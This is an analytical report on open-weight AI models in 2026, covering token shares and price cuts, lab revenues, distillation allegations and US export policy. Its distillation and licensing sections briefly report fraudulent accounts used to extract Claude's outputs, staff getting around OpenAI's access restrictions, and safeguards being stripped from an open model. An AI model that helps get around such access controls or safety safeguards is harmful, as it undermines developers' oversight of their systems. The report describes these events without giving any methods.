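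The discount is smaller between models of similar quality. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. In July the investor Tunguz (2026) put the price of the median open-weight frontier model only about 15% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less than GPT-5.2.

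These discounts can also disappear quickly. Thirty percent of Fable 5's list price is about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By the end of September, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, for $2 and $10. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the data scientist Woolf (2026) found this model comparable to OpenAI's flagship.

### Where customers send their tokens

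Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to whichever model they choose. The figures below come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) for April and June, its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* for July, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) for August. If open models have a share *q* of tokens and a share *s* of spending, their average price per token is *s*/*q* times the gateway's average, and that of closed models is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*) times the gateway's average. The last column divides the closed models' average price by the open models' average price.

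| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | At least 3 times |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | At least 9.8 times |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% | 5.7 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |

In October, heise online (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70%. These figures cover one gateway, whose customers have already set up their software to switch models easily. They mostly exclude people who use Claude or ChatGPT by subscription. A minority of customers also produced much of the early growth. In June, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

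Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the gateway's average price per token fell 23.2% in August. If the July average is set at $1, the average closed token cost about $1.42 in July and $1.50 in August, while the average open token fell from 25 cents to 19. The overall average fell because customers used more open models and paid less per token for them. The closed average probably rose because customers moved their cheapest work elsewhere and kept paying for the best closed models.

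The same figures imply that Vercel's customers spent less on closed models in August than in July, unless the gateway's total token volume grew by more than about 38%. It had grown 29% in June. A drop in spending would mean lost sales for closed models, but one month on one gateway isn't much evidence, and spending on them had risen by at least a fifth in June.

Google seems to have lost the most to open models on the OpenRouter gateway. Its share of tokens for personal assistants fell by more than half in July, and most of the token share it lost went to DeepSeek. Mozilla found that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter that month had open weights. But Woolf calls OpenRouter the place people go for open-weight models, so its figures overstate their share of the whole market.

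Independent hosts also handle large volumes. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. At an assumed average of 10 cents per million tokens, that volume would bring in $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. This is a lot of revenue for a host but only about 2% of Anthropic's annual sales at its October pace.

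### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices repeatedly between July and September. The prices below are from Woolf's timeline, in dollars per million tokens. A cache read is the reuse of text the model has already processed, and it is billed at a discount. This matters for agents because they reread the whole conversation at every step.

| Model | Date | Input | Output | Cache read |
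|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | April | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.0028 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 30 July | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |

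The 80% cut to Luna's price in July is the cut most likely to have been a response to an open release. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task with the announcement, and Woolf points out that at its old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on that chart. Competition with Anthropic alone does not easily explain such a large cut five weeks after launch.

The September cuts are harder to explain. 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型* (2026) attributes them to continuing pressure from Chinese open-weight models and cites Vercel's data, but growth in those models' usage doesn't show why OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. The two companies announced their cuts within hours of each other. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, blamed a price war between them, which he said was reducing their ability to profit from AI (Nolan (2026), in *What AI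 slowdown?*).

Both companies said they were passing on savings from more efficient models. Those savings explain how they could afford the price cuts, but without competitors they could have kept the money. Open weights probably added to the pressure to cut prices, especially on cheap models, though nobody has separated their effect from that of the companies' rivalry with each other.

At the top of the market, customers do pay a premium for the best model, but it can shrink within weeks. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's input and output prices, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same $10 for input and $50 for output. But Fable 5.1 also lowered the cache price, and Woolf estimates that this alone made Fable 70–75% cheaper for programming agents. Three weeks later Anthropic offered Opus 5.5, which it said performed at Fable 5.1's level, for less than half the list price.

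DeepSeek, by contrast, raised its output prices on 16 August by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. If even the smaller increase applied to V4 Flash, its output would cost about 64 cents, more than GPT-6 Luna's. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone host its models, so a large rise risks losing customers to other hosts unless they also have high costs or too few chips. DeepSeek's very low spring prices may have been too low to sustain.

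### Whether models become a commodity

Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that if open models stay capable enough at a fraction of the cost, customers may treat all models as interchangeable, and the leaders' profit margins will collapse. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) offers some support, finding "no clear capability moats" because open models kept catching up on one test after another. Any fixed level of ability does become cheap. According to Mozilla, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months.

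But leaders don't sell a fixed level of ability. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, yet they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, so graders should prefer its work about 63% of the time. That can easily justify paying three times as much for a lawyer or engineer whose time costs far more than the tokens, but a company sorting millions of support emails has little reason to pay the difference. Interconnects similarly expects open models to win repetitive automation and closed models to dominate where users keep bringing new problems.

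Suppose a leader starts with all the customers in a market of easy and hard tasks. In the second year, an open model takes most of the easy tasks, and the leader halves its price on the tasks it keeps. The leader's new model can also do many more hard tasks than its old one. The figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 with the open model | Year 2 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's easy tasks | 800 million at $0.10 | 400 million at $0.05 | 1 billion at $0.10 |
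| Leader's hard tasks | 20 million at $1 | 130 million at $1 | 130 million at $1 |
| Open model's easy tasks | None | 1.2 billion at $0.02 | None |
| Leader's revenue | $100 million | $150 million | $230 million |

With the open model, the leader's share of tasks falls from 100% to 31%, but its revenue still rises by half. The open model does the other 69% of tasks for 14% of the money, roughly the pattern on Vercel's gateway. The leader earns $80 million less than it would have without the open model, money it could have spent on computing or research. Real accounts never include the case without the open model, shown in the last column, so fast growth isn't proof that open weights have done no damage.

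The result depends on the hard tasks. If the new model had brought the total to only 50 million, the leader's revenue would have fallen to $70 million. Once open models can do this year's hard tasks, the leader needs new ones that open models can't do.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both grew quickly while open models were gaining usage. The quarterly revenue figures come from Wheatley (2026), *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Annualized revenue extends a recent pace of sales to a full year.

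| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 45% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating result | Adjusted profit of 11% of revenue | Loss of about $10.9 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |

The two operating results aren't directly comparable, because an adjusted profit leaves out some costs. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书曝光*. In October 2026 alone, its annualized revenue rose by $10 billion, and 11,900 customers were paying it more than $100,000 a year (钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026)). OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in one quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), which is also the source for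 OpenAI's loss.

Customers do complain about cost. In June, Matt Rogers, head of the appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors its growth may slow sharply. So far, though, lost sales have been small compared with new ones.

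### Whether any leader has slowed

Anthropic shows no sign of having less to spend on training. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Mowshowitz considered 45% growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards, but blamed unpopular Claude models, data-retention problems with Fable, strong competition from Astra and perhaps the season. In July, SemiAnalysis' *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over 1B* predicted that Anthropic's margins would pay for models that extend its lead over open and closed competitors.

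OpenAI is a more plausible case. Its annualized revenue did not grow between September and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). But OpenAI had just halved some of its prices, so customers may have been using its models much more even though revenue was flat. Anthropic was still growing quickly in October, which suggests that OpenAI's trouble had more to do with its closest rival than with free weights. Open models could still be part of the explanation, because OpenAI sells cheaper models than Anthropic does, and those compete most directly with DeepSeek.

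Open weights have therefore probably lowered prices, and they have clearly taken a large share of low-priced work, but there is no good evidence that they have slowed research at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's investors are still covering its losses. They might stop if they concluded that customers will not pay more for better models, and this would affect OpenAI well before Anthropic.

A company can lose most of the tokens and still earn more, so monthly dollar spending on closed models would be more useful than token shares. The Databricks AI Index tracks spending across thousands of enterprises, but it values tokens at list prices, which misses private discounts. The most direct evidence would be a fall in a leader's gross margin (revenue minus the cost of running its models, as a share of revenue) soon after a strong open release, followed by delayed or cancelled orders for training computers.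 Larger losses on models like Luna, which have a close open substitute, than on models like Astra, which don't, would help rule out the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic as the cause.

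## How much open weights contributed to followers' progress

Open weights don't seem to have slowed OpenAI or Anthropic, so if they have shortened anyone's lead, they did it mainly by helping followers move faster. Followers improved quickly as open models got better. But over the same years chips improved, researchers changed employers, and several Chinese developers allegedly trained their models on the output of American ones. Any of these could explain the progress. To find the effect of open weights, we have to estimate how far behind the followers would be if nobody had published any.

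### What each developer took from others

The table covers ten developers that have reached the frontier or come close. All of them build on the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so the third column lists only later borrowing.

| Developer | Started from another's weights | Took over a published design | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No sign of it | No sign of it | Design of its closed models since GPT-4 |
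| Google | No sign of it | No sign of it | Most of Gemini's design |
| Anthropic | No sign of it | No sign of it | Design of every Claude model |
| xAI | No sign of it | Unclear; Grok 2.5 had a fairly standard design | Design of later Grok models |
| Meta | No sign of it | Yes, parts of PaLM and GPT-NeoX in the first LLaMA | Design of Muse Wonder |
| DeepSeek | Only for small side models | Yes, LLaMA's at first; V3's was largely its own | Training data |
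| Alibaba | No sign of it | Unclear; Qwen3 resembles DeepSeek V3 | Design of the closed Max models |
| Moonshot | No sign of it | Yes, DeepSeek V3's in Kimi K2 | Training data |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No sign of it | Yes, three DeepSeek methods in GLM-5 | Most training data |
| Mistral | Yes, Llama 2 in one early model | Yes, DeepSeek V3's in Mistral Large 3 | How it trained Large 3 |

There is no evidence that any of the ten built its best current model on someone else's weights. Mistral came closest, with a retrained Llama 2 that leaked under the name Miqu. Cursor and Cognition build on other companies' weights, but neither has led across a broad set of tests.

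The evidence is better for some rows than for others. Kimi K2's weights are public, and the model has more experts per layer than DeepSeek V3, so Moonshot can't simply have continued training V3. Outsiders can't inspect Claude or Gemini, but their developers had little reason to start from open weights weaker than their own. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about six months before Meta announced LLaMA.

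Lambert came to a similar view after visiting Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. In the interview with Shao, he said that if DeepSeek's models served as a common base, the other laboratories would only do post-training. Instead, some train their own base models at extreme cost. One laboratory described a pretraining run so long that Lambert wondered whether the company would have survived if it had failed. The laboratories do test DeepSeek's new methods, but drop those that don't improve their own models.

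At this level, the weights themselves seem to have contributed almost nothing directly, but the designs published with them clearly helped Moonshot, Zhipu and Mistral. The table can't show who trained on whose outputs, because none of the ten publishes the full training data of its best models.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing

The followers' biggest handicap is computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The gap in computing power used for single training runs is just as large. The estimates and scores below are from an edition of the ECI that Epoch AI compiled around the end of 2025.

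| Model | Date | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5 three months later, using about a sixteenth of the compute. Grok 4 scored two points higher than Kimi but used more than 100 times as much compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about as much as the Kimi and Qwen models and scored more than five points lower. OpenAI may not have put its full effort into a model it gave away, but the comparison provides no evidence that the leaders have a secret method for matching Qwen with far less compute.

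The followers remain behind. Epoch found that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3 that put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July 2026. Comparing fitted trend lines gave 6.1 months, so K3 was roughly the usual distance behind. The US–China gap isn't the same as the lag of open-weight models, because ByteDance keeps its best models closed, while Meta and Amazon publish the weights of some of theirs.

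A rough calculation shows how much there is to explain. Call a developer's computing multiplied by the efficiency of its methods its effective computing. Suppose the leaders' effective computing grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from more chips and threefold from better methods. A follower with a tenth of the computing and equally good methods is then behind by

ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months

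If effective computing grows twelvefold a year, a lag of seven months corresponds to a ratio of 12^(7/12) ≈ 4.3 instead of 10. The follower must therefore get about 2.3 times as much from each unit of computing as the leader does. If growth is only sixfold a year, the figure is 3.5. Both growth rates are assumptions, but under either one followers need a moderate advantage in efficiency. Assuming that followers have equally good methods is also generous, because they have to work out what the leaders are doing.

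Epoch considers three ways followers might narrow the gap with leaders: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each works only if it helps followers more than leaders.

Followers' own inventions probably don't explain their progress. DeepSeek has produced important methods, but scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which can also afford to run more experiments. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

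Copying can be fast even without weights. Within seven months, academics who knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, got fairly close to its performance, scoring 80.3% on one measure to DeepMind's 90.2%. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers had reasoning models within months, and Epoch heard second-hand that Anthropic needed about two weeks. Moonshot announced its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so it can't have relied on R1's weights.

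Leaders can also copy followers, and making a known method work takes resources. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch doubts that copying gives followers much of an advantage.

Followers also save money by waiting for data. A Beijing researcher told Shao that American laboratories often buy specialised datasets under contracts that give them exclusive access for a while. Chinese developers wait two or three months for the contract to run out, then pay a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This would let them follow a few months behind at low cost, even without open weights.

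### Distillation from closed models

The main rival explanation for the followers' progress is that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September the figure for Alibaba had grown about fivefold, judging by the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

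The last column uses the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange assumed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

| Developer | Reported | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
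| Alibaba | June 2026 | 29 million | 290–725 billion |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

For comparison, the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned its open model Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens. Interconnects concluded that the amounts for MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but did not consider distillation a crucial factor. It called DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible. The number of tokens alone doesn't establish that, since DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to turn Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models. But the claim is more plausible given that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model of its own, and that some of its alleged requests had Claude grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones.

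OpenAI has made accusations too, telling a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions (Just Security). The case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more disputed. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology director, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese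 lab of distilling models*).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The second point is true, but it doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts.

Fable 5 probably contributed little to K3. Anthropic released it only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so its outputs could have entered only the last part of K3's training. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks it likely had no effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, suspects that Moonshot distilled largely from Fable, but considers distillation far from a full explanation for K3. Earlier Claude models could have contributed for much longer.

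Epoch estimates a larger benefit from distillation than Lambert's view would suggest. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, with a method that included distillation. Epoch treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution in this case, because other parts of the method also helped. It also cites OpenAI's smaller models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation shrinks a tenfold computing gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

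This fits what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website in July 2026, that distillation can bring China "within a few months of the US frontier" but not level with it. In the calculation above, followers needed an advantage of 2.3 to 3.5 times. Distillation could supply all of that, but copied designs and careful engineering could supply part of it too, so the size of the gap doesn't show which of these did. If every channel were as strong as its advocates believe, the Chinese developers should be less than seven months behind.

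Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which brings the larger gains. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without such a starting point, and it worked, though less efficiently. Beren also compares distillation to American laboratories' practice of paying experts to write out solutions. Chinese developers could hire experts too, but they use Claude because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and worse for the independent laboratories than for large companies with their own data.

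Open weights and distillation also overlap as explanations, because an open model can be the teacher. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines did its own pretraining for Inkling but started fine-tuning it with text generated by Kimi K2.5. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models may be easier to learn from. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, publishing its weights passed some of what it learned to companies that had not used fraudulent accounts to access Claude.

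### The three leads without open releases

Without open-weight releases, the first developer's lead over the second would probably have been about the same, and a difference of more than a few weeks would be surprising. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained their own models throughout, and copied each other's discoveries without access to the weights. Reading DeepSeek's reports may have saved them some research, but the reports were available to all three.

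Without open-weight releases, there would be no open-weight model to compare with the closed frontier, so the sensible comparison is with the developers that now publish weights, such as Moonshot. Without DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot would have had to choose a design that nobody had yet used at that scale. Under the twelvefold assumption, a method that gets 1.5 times as much from the same computing saves two months, and one that gets twice as much saves a little over three. A reasonable guess is therefore that Moonshot would lose two or three months, or less if DeepSeek published the same methods without the weights.

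Open weights made a much larger difference to the wider field. After GPT-3, outsiders waited about two years for a comparable model whose weights they could get, and pretraining a leading model has become far more expensive since. Without open releases, most universities and small companies would still have no strong model to modify. They could still use strong models by renting access, so the main loss would be in what they could build.

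### How large the indirect effects could be

Open weights may have contributed greatly to followers' progress even if Moonshot didn't copy V3's weights. Releases gave thousands of researchers large models to practise on, and developers could test training methods without paying for pretraining each time. Cursor, for example, moved from training Kimi K2.5 further to training its own competitor to Claude and GPT from scratch. A company that began with other people's weights could reach the frontier this way with a final model that contained none of them.

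The number of competent followers also matters. Interconnects counts about four substantial providers of closed models and many more of open ones. Suppose each capable follower has a 20% chance of matching the leader's newest model within six months. With ten independent followers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, even though none of them is any faster. The true increase is smaller because real followers use similar methods and tend to fail together. But if open weights helped create even a few of these companies, the gap between the leader and the best follower shrank as a result.

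The opposing case starts from Epoch's point that a gain for everyone doesn't change the ratio. If a leader has 100 units of computing and a follower has 10, a published method that doubles what both get from their chips gives them the equivalent of 200 and 20, and the leader still has ten times as much. The follower gains on the leader only if the leader already had an equally good method. In that case the leader was already at 200, and publication cuts the ratio from 20 to 10. So the effect of DeepSeek's releases on the leaders' advantage depends heavily on what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already knew in 2024, which they haven't said.

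Other routes to the frontier also seem to work. xAI, founded in 2023, relied on enormous computing power, and ByteDance is one of the strongest Chinese developers though it has kept its best models closed. Epoch thinks the US–China gap has stayed roughly constant. Tang Jie of Zhipu, one of the companies that borrowed most from DeepSeek, said the gap may be widening. If open designs contributed much to progress at the frontier, the developers using them should have gained on the leaders more steadily.

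The second case is stronger for the leading developer's advantage over its nearest rival, where the opposing case has little direct evidence. Indirect effects on the gap between the leaders and Moonshot or Zhipu are plausible and probably add up to months. The examples of xAI and ByteDance don't rule this out, because both companies could learn from open releases without publishing anything important themselves.

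### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train two models with the same data and computing, one with V3's design and one with a design from before DeepSeek's releases. A saving of a tenth of the computing from the newer design can't explain much of the followers' progress, but a saving of two thirds could explain nearly all of the efficiency advantage they need. The leaders would also have to reveal whether they had similar designs before DeepSeek published, perhaps by releasing an old model as xAI did with Grok 2.5.

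Changes in who publishes would provide a natural experiment. If DeepSeek stopped releasing weights and detailed reports, developers that had relied on its designs should fall further behind than those that mostly use their own. The comparison should use private tests because *How far behind are open models?* found a much longer lag on private tests than on public ones.

scaling01 suggests gauging the role of distillation by looking at hacking and dangerous biology, where closed models refuse many requests and so provide less useful training material. A follower that depends on their answers should be unusually weak in those areas. GLM-5.2's results on long network attacks seemed to fit that prediction. But in September Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry also reported. Unless Zhipu got around Claude's refusals, it must have developed much of that skill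 itself or obtained it by training on other models' answers.

Models that leaders withhold offer another test of whether followers depend on distillation, because nobody outside can train on their answers. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and access was still limited when Anthropic launched it in April. scaling01 projected from trend lines that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level on the ECI around 23 December. If followers keep matching withheld models as quickly as they matched public ones, distillation from the newest models can't explain why they stay close to the leaders.

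## Whether governments and licences can stop the spread

A government can shut off a closed model by sending an order to one company. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person, in the US or abroad, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

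No order could do the same to Kimi K3, because other people have had copies since 27 July 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that existing rules aren't equipped for models that can't be withdrawn after release. A government or developer can still prevent the release of a model's weights, withhold later models, or limit who may use the copies already in circulation.

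### What licences have achieved

Licences are mostly meant to limit who may use a model, and they work best on companies that are easy to find and have money to lose. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership, and the largest hosts of K3 have to negotiate with Moonshot. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says that Moonshot's paid API revenue has reportedly tripled since K3's release. The licence may have helped, but having a much better model to sell would also have raised revenue.

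Licences have done much less to control individuals. They didn't stop people from stripping the safeguards from Ergo or sharing LLaMA by torrent. Breaches can also be hard to detect. Outsiders worked out that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, but they may never examine a modified model that a company runs only on its own servers.

Courts have given little guidance on these clauses. GitHub acted on Meta's copyright complaint about LLaMA without any judge deciding whether Meta held a copyright in the weights. That question is unsettled in the United States, because copyright protects human authorship and a training program sets the weights. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a licence is only a contract, and someone who gets the file from a torrent may never have agreed to it.

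A developer can write stricter terms for its next model, as Moonshot did for K3, but people can keep using K2 under the old terms. Licences have helped developers collect money from large companies, but there is little sign that they have slowed the spread of weights.

### American policy before Kimi K3

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It thought the evidence was insufficient to justify limits, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

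The Biden administration's export rule of 13 January 2025 required licences for exporting advanced chips and the weights of some closed models, but it too excluded published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. Among closed models, it covered only those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵, so Meta would not have needed a licence to export its weights even if it had kept them closed.

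The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the Commerce Department said it would not enforce certain new requirements, but that older limits on selling chips to Chinese companies stayed in force. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to publish open models but left the decision to them.

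Officials were less relaxed about Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 they considered four measures:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, Commerce's trade blacklist
- a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
- an executive order making companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches
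- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

Congress has restricted only the government's own use of DeepSeek's models. The defence budget bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove them from its systems. Sharma thinks Congress has limited itself to government purchasing because a ban on downloads might not be lawful.

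### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. Within days, Axios reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. One of its sources said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

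The administration's public complaint was narrower. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale but defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft.

Officials privately considered broader measures, including barring American cloud companies from doing business with the makers of Chinese open models, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List.

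Much of the American industry answered that day with an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text. The letter, which does not mention China, argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training one from scratch, and that they create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as models. It accepts that nobody can control weights after release, but says that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It calls for more computing for start-ups and researchers, shared training data, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

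The list of signatories grew for weeks, so counts differ. On 27 July Axios described them as a few big names and dozens of other companies. A copy from late August lists about 270 organisations, including Anthropic's investor Amazon. Many of them had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, cloud companies rent those chips out, and Cognition builds its products on Kimi. Nearly 200 start-ups also told the administration in writing that they couldn't absorb the cost of frontier models, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*. Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicted that a ban would instantly put hundreds of companies out of business.

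### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted

Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. That risk doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army.

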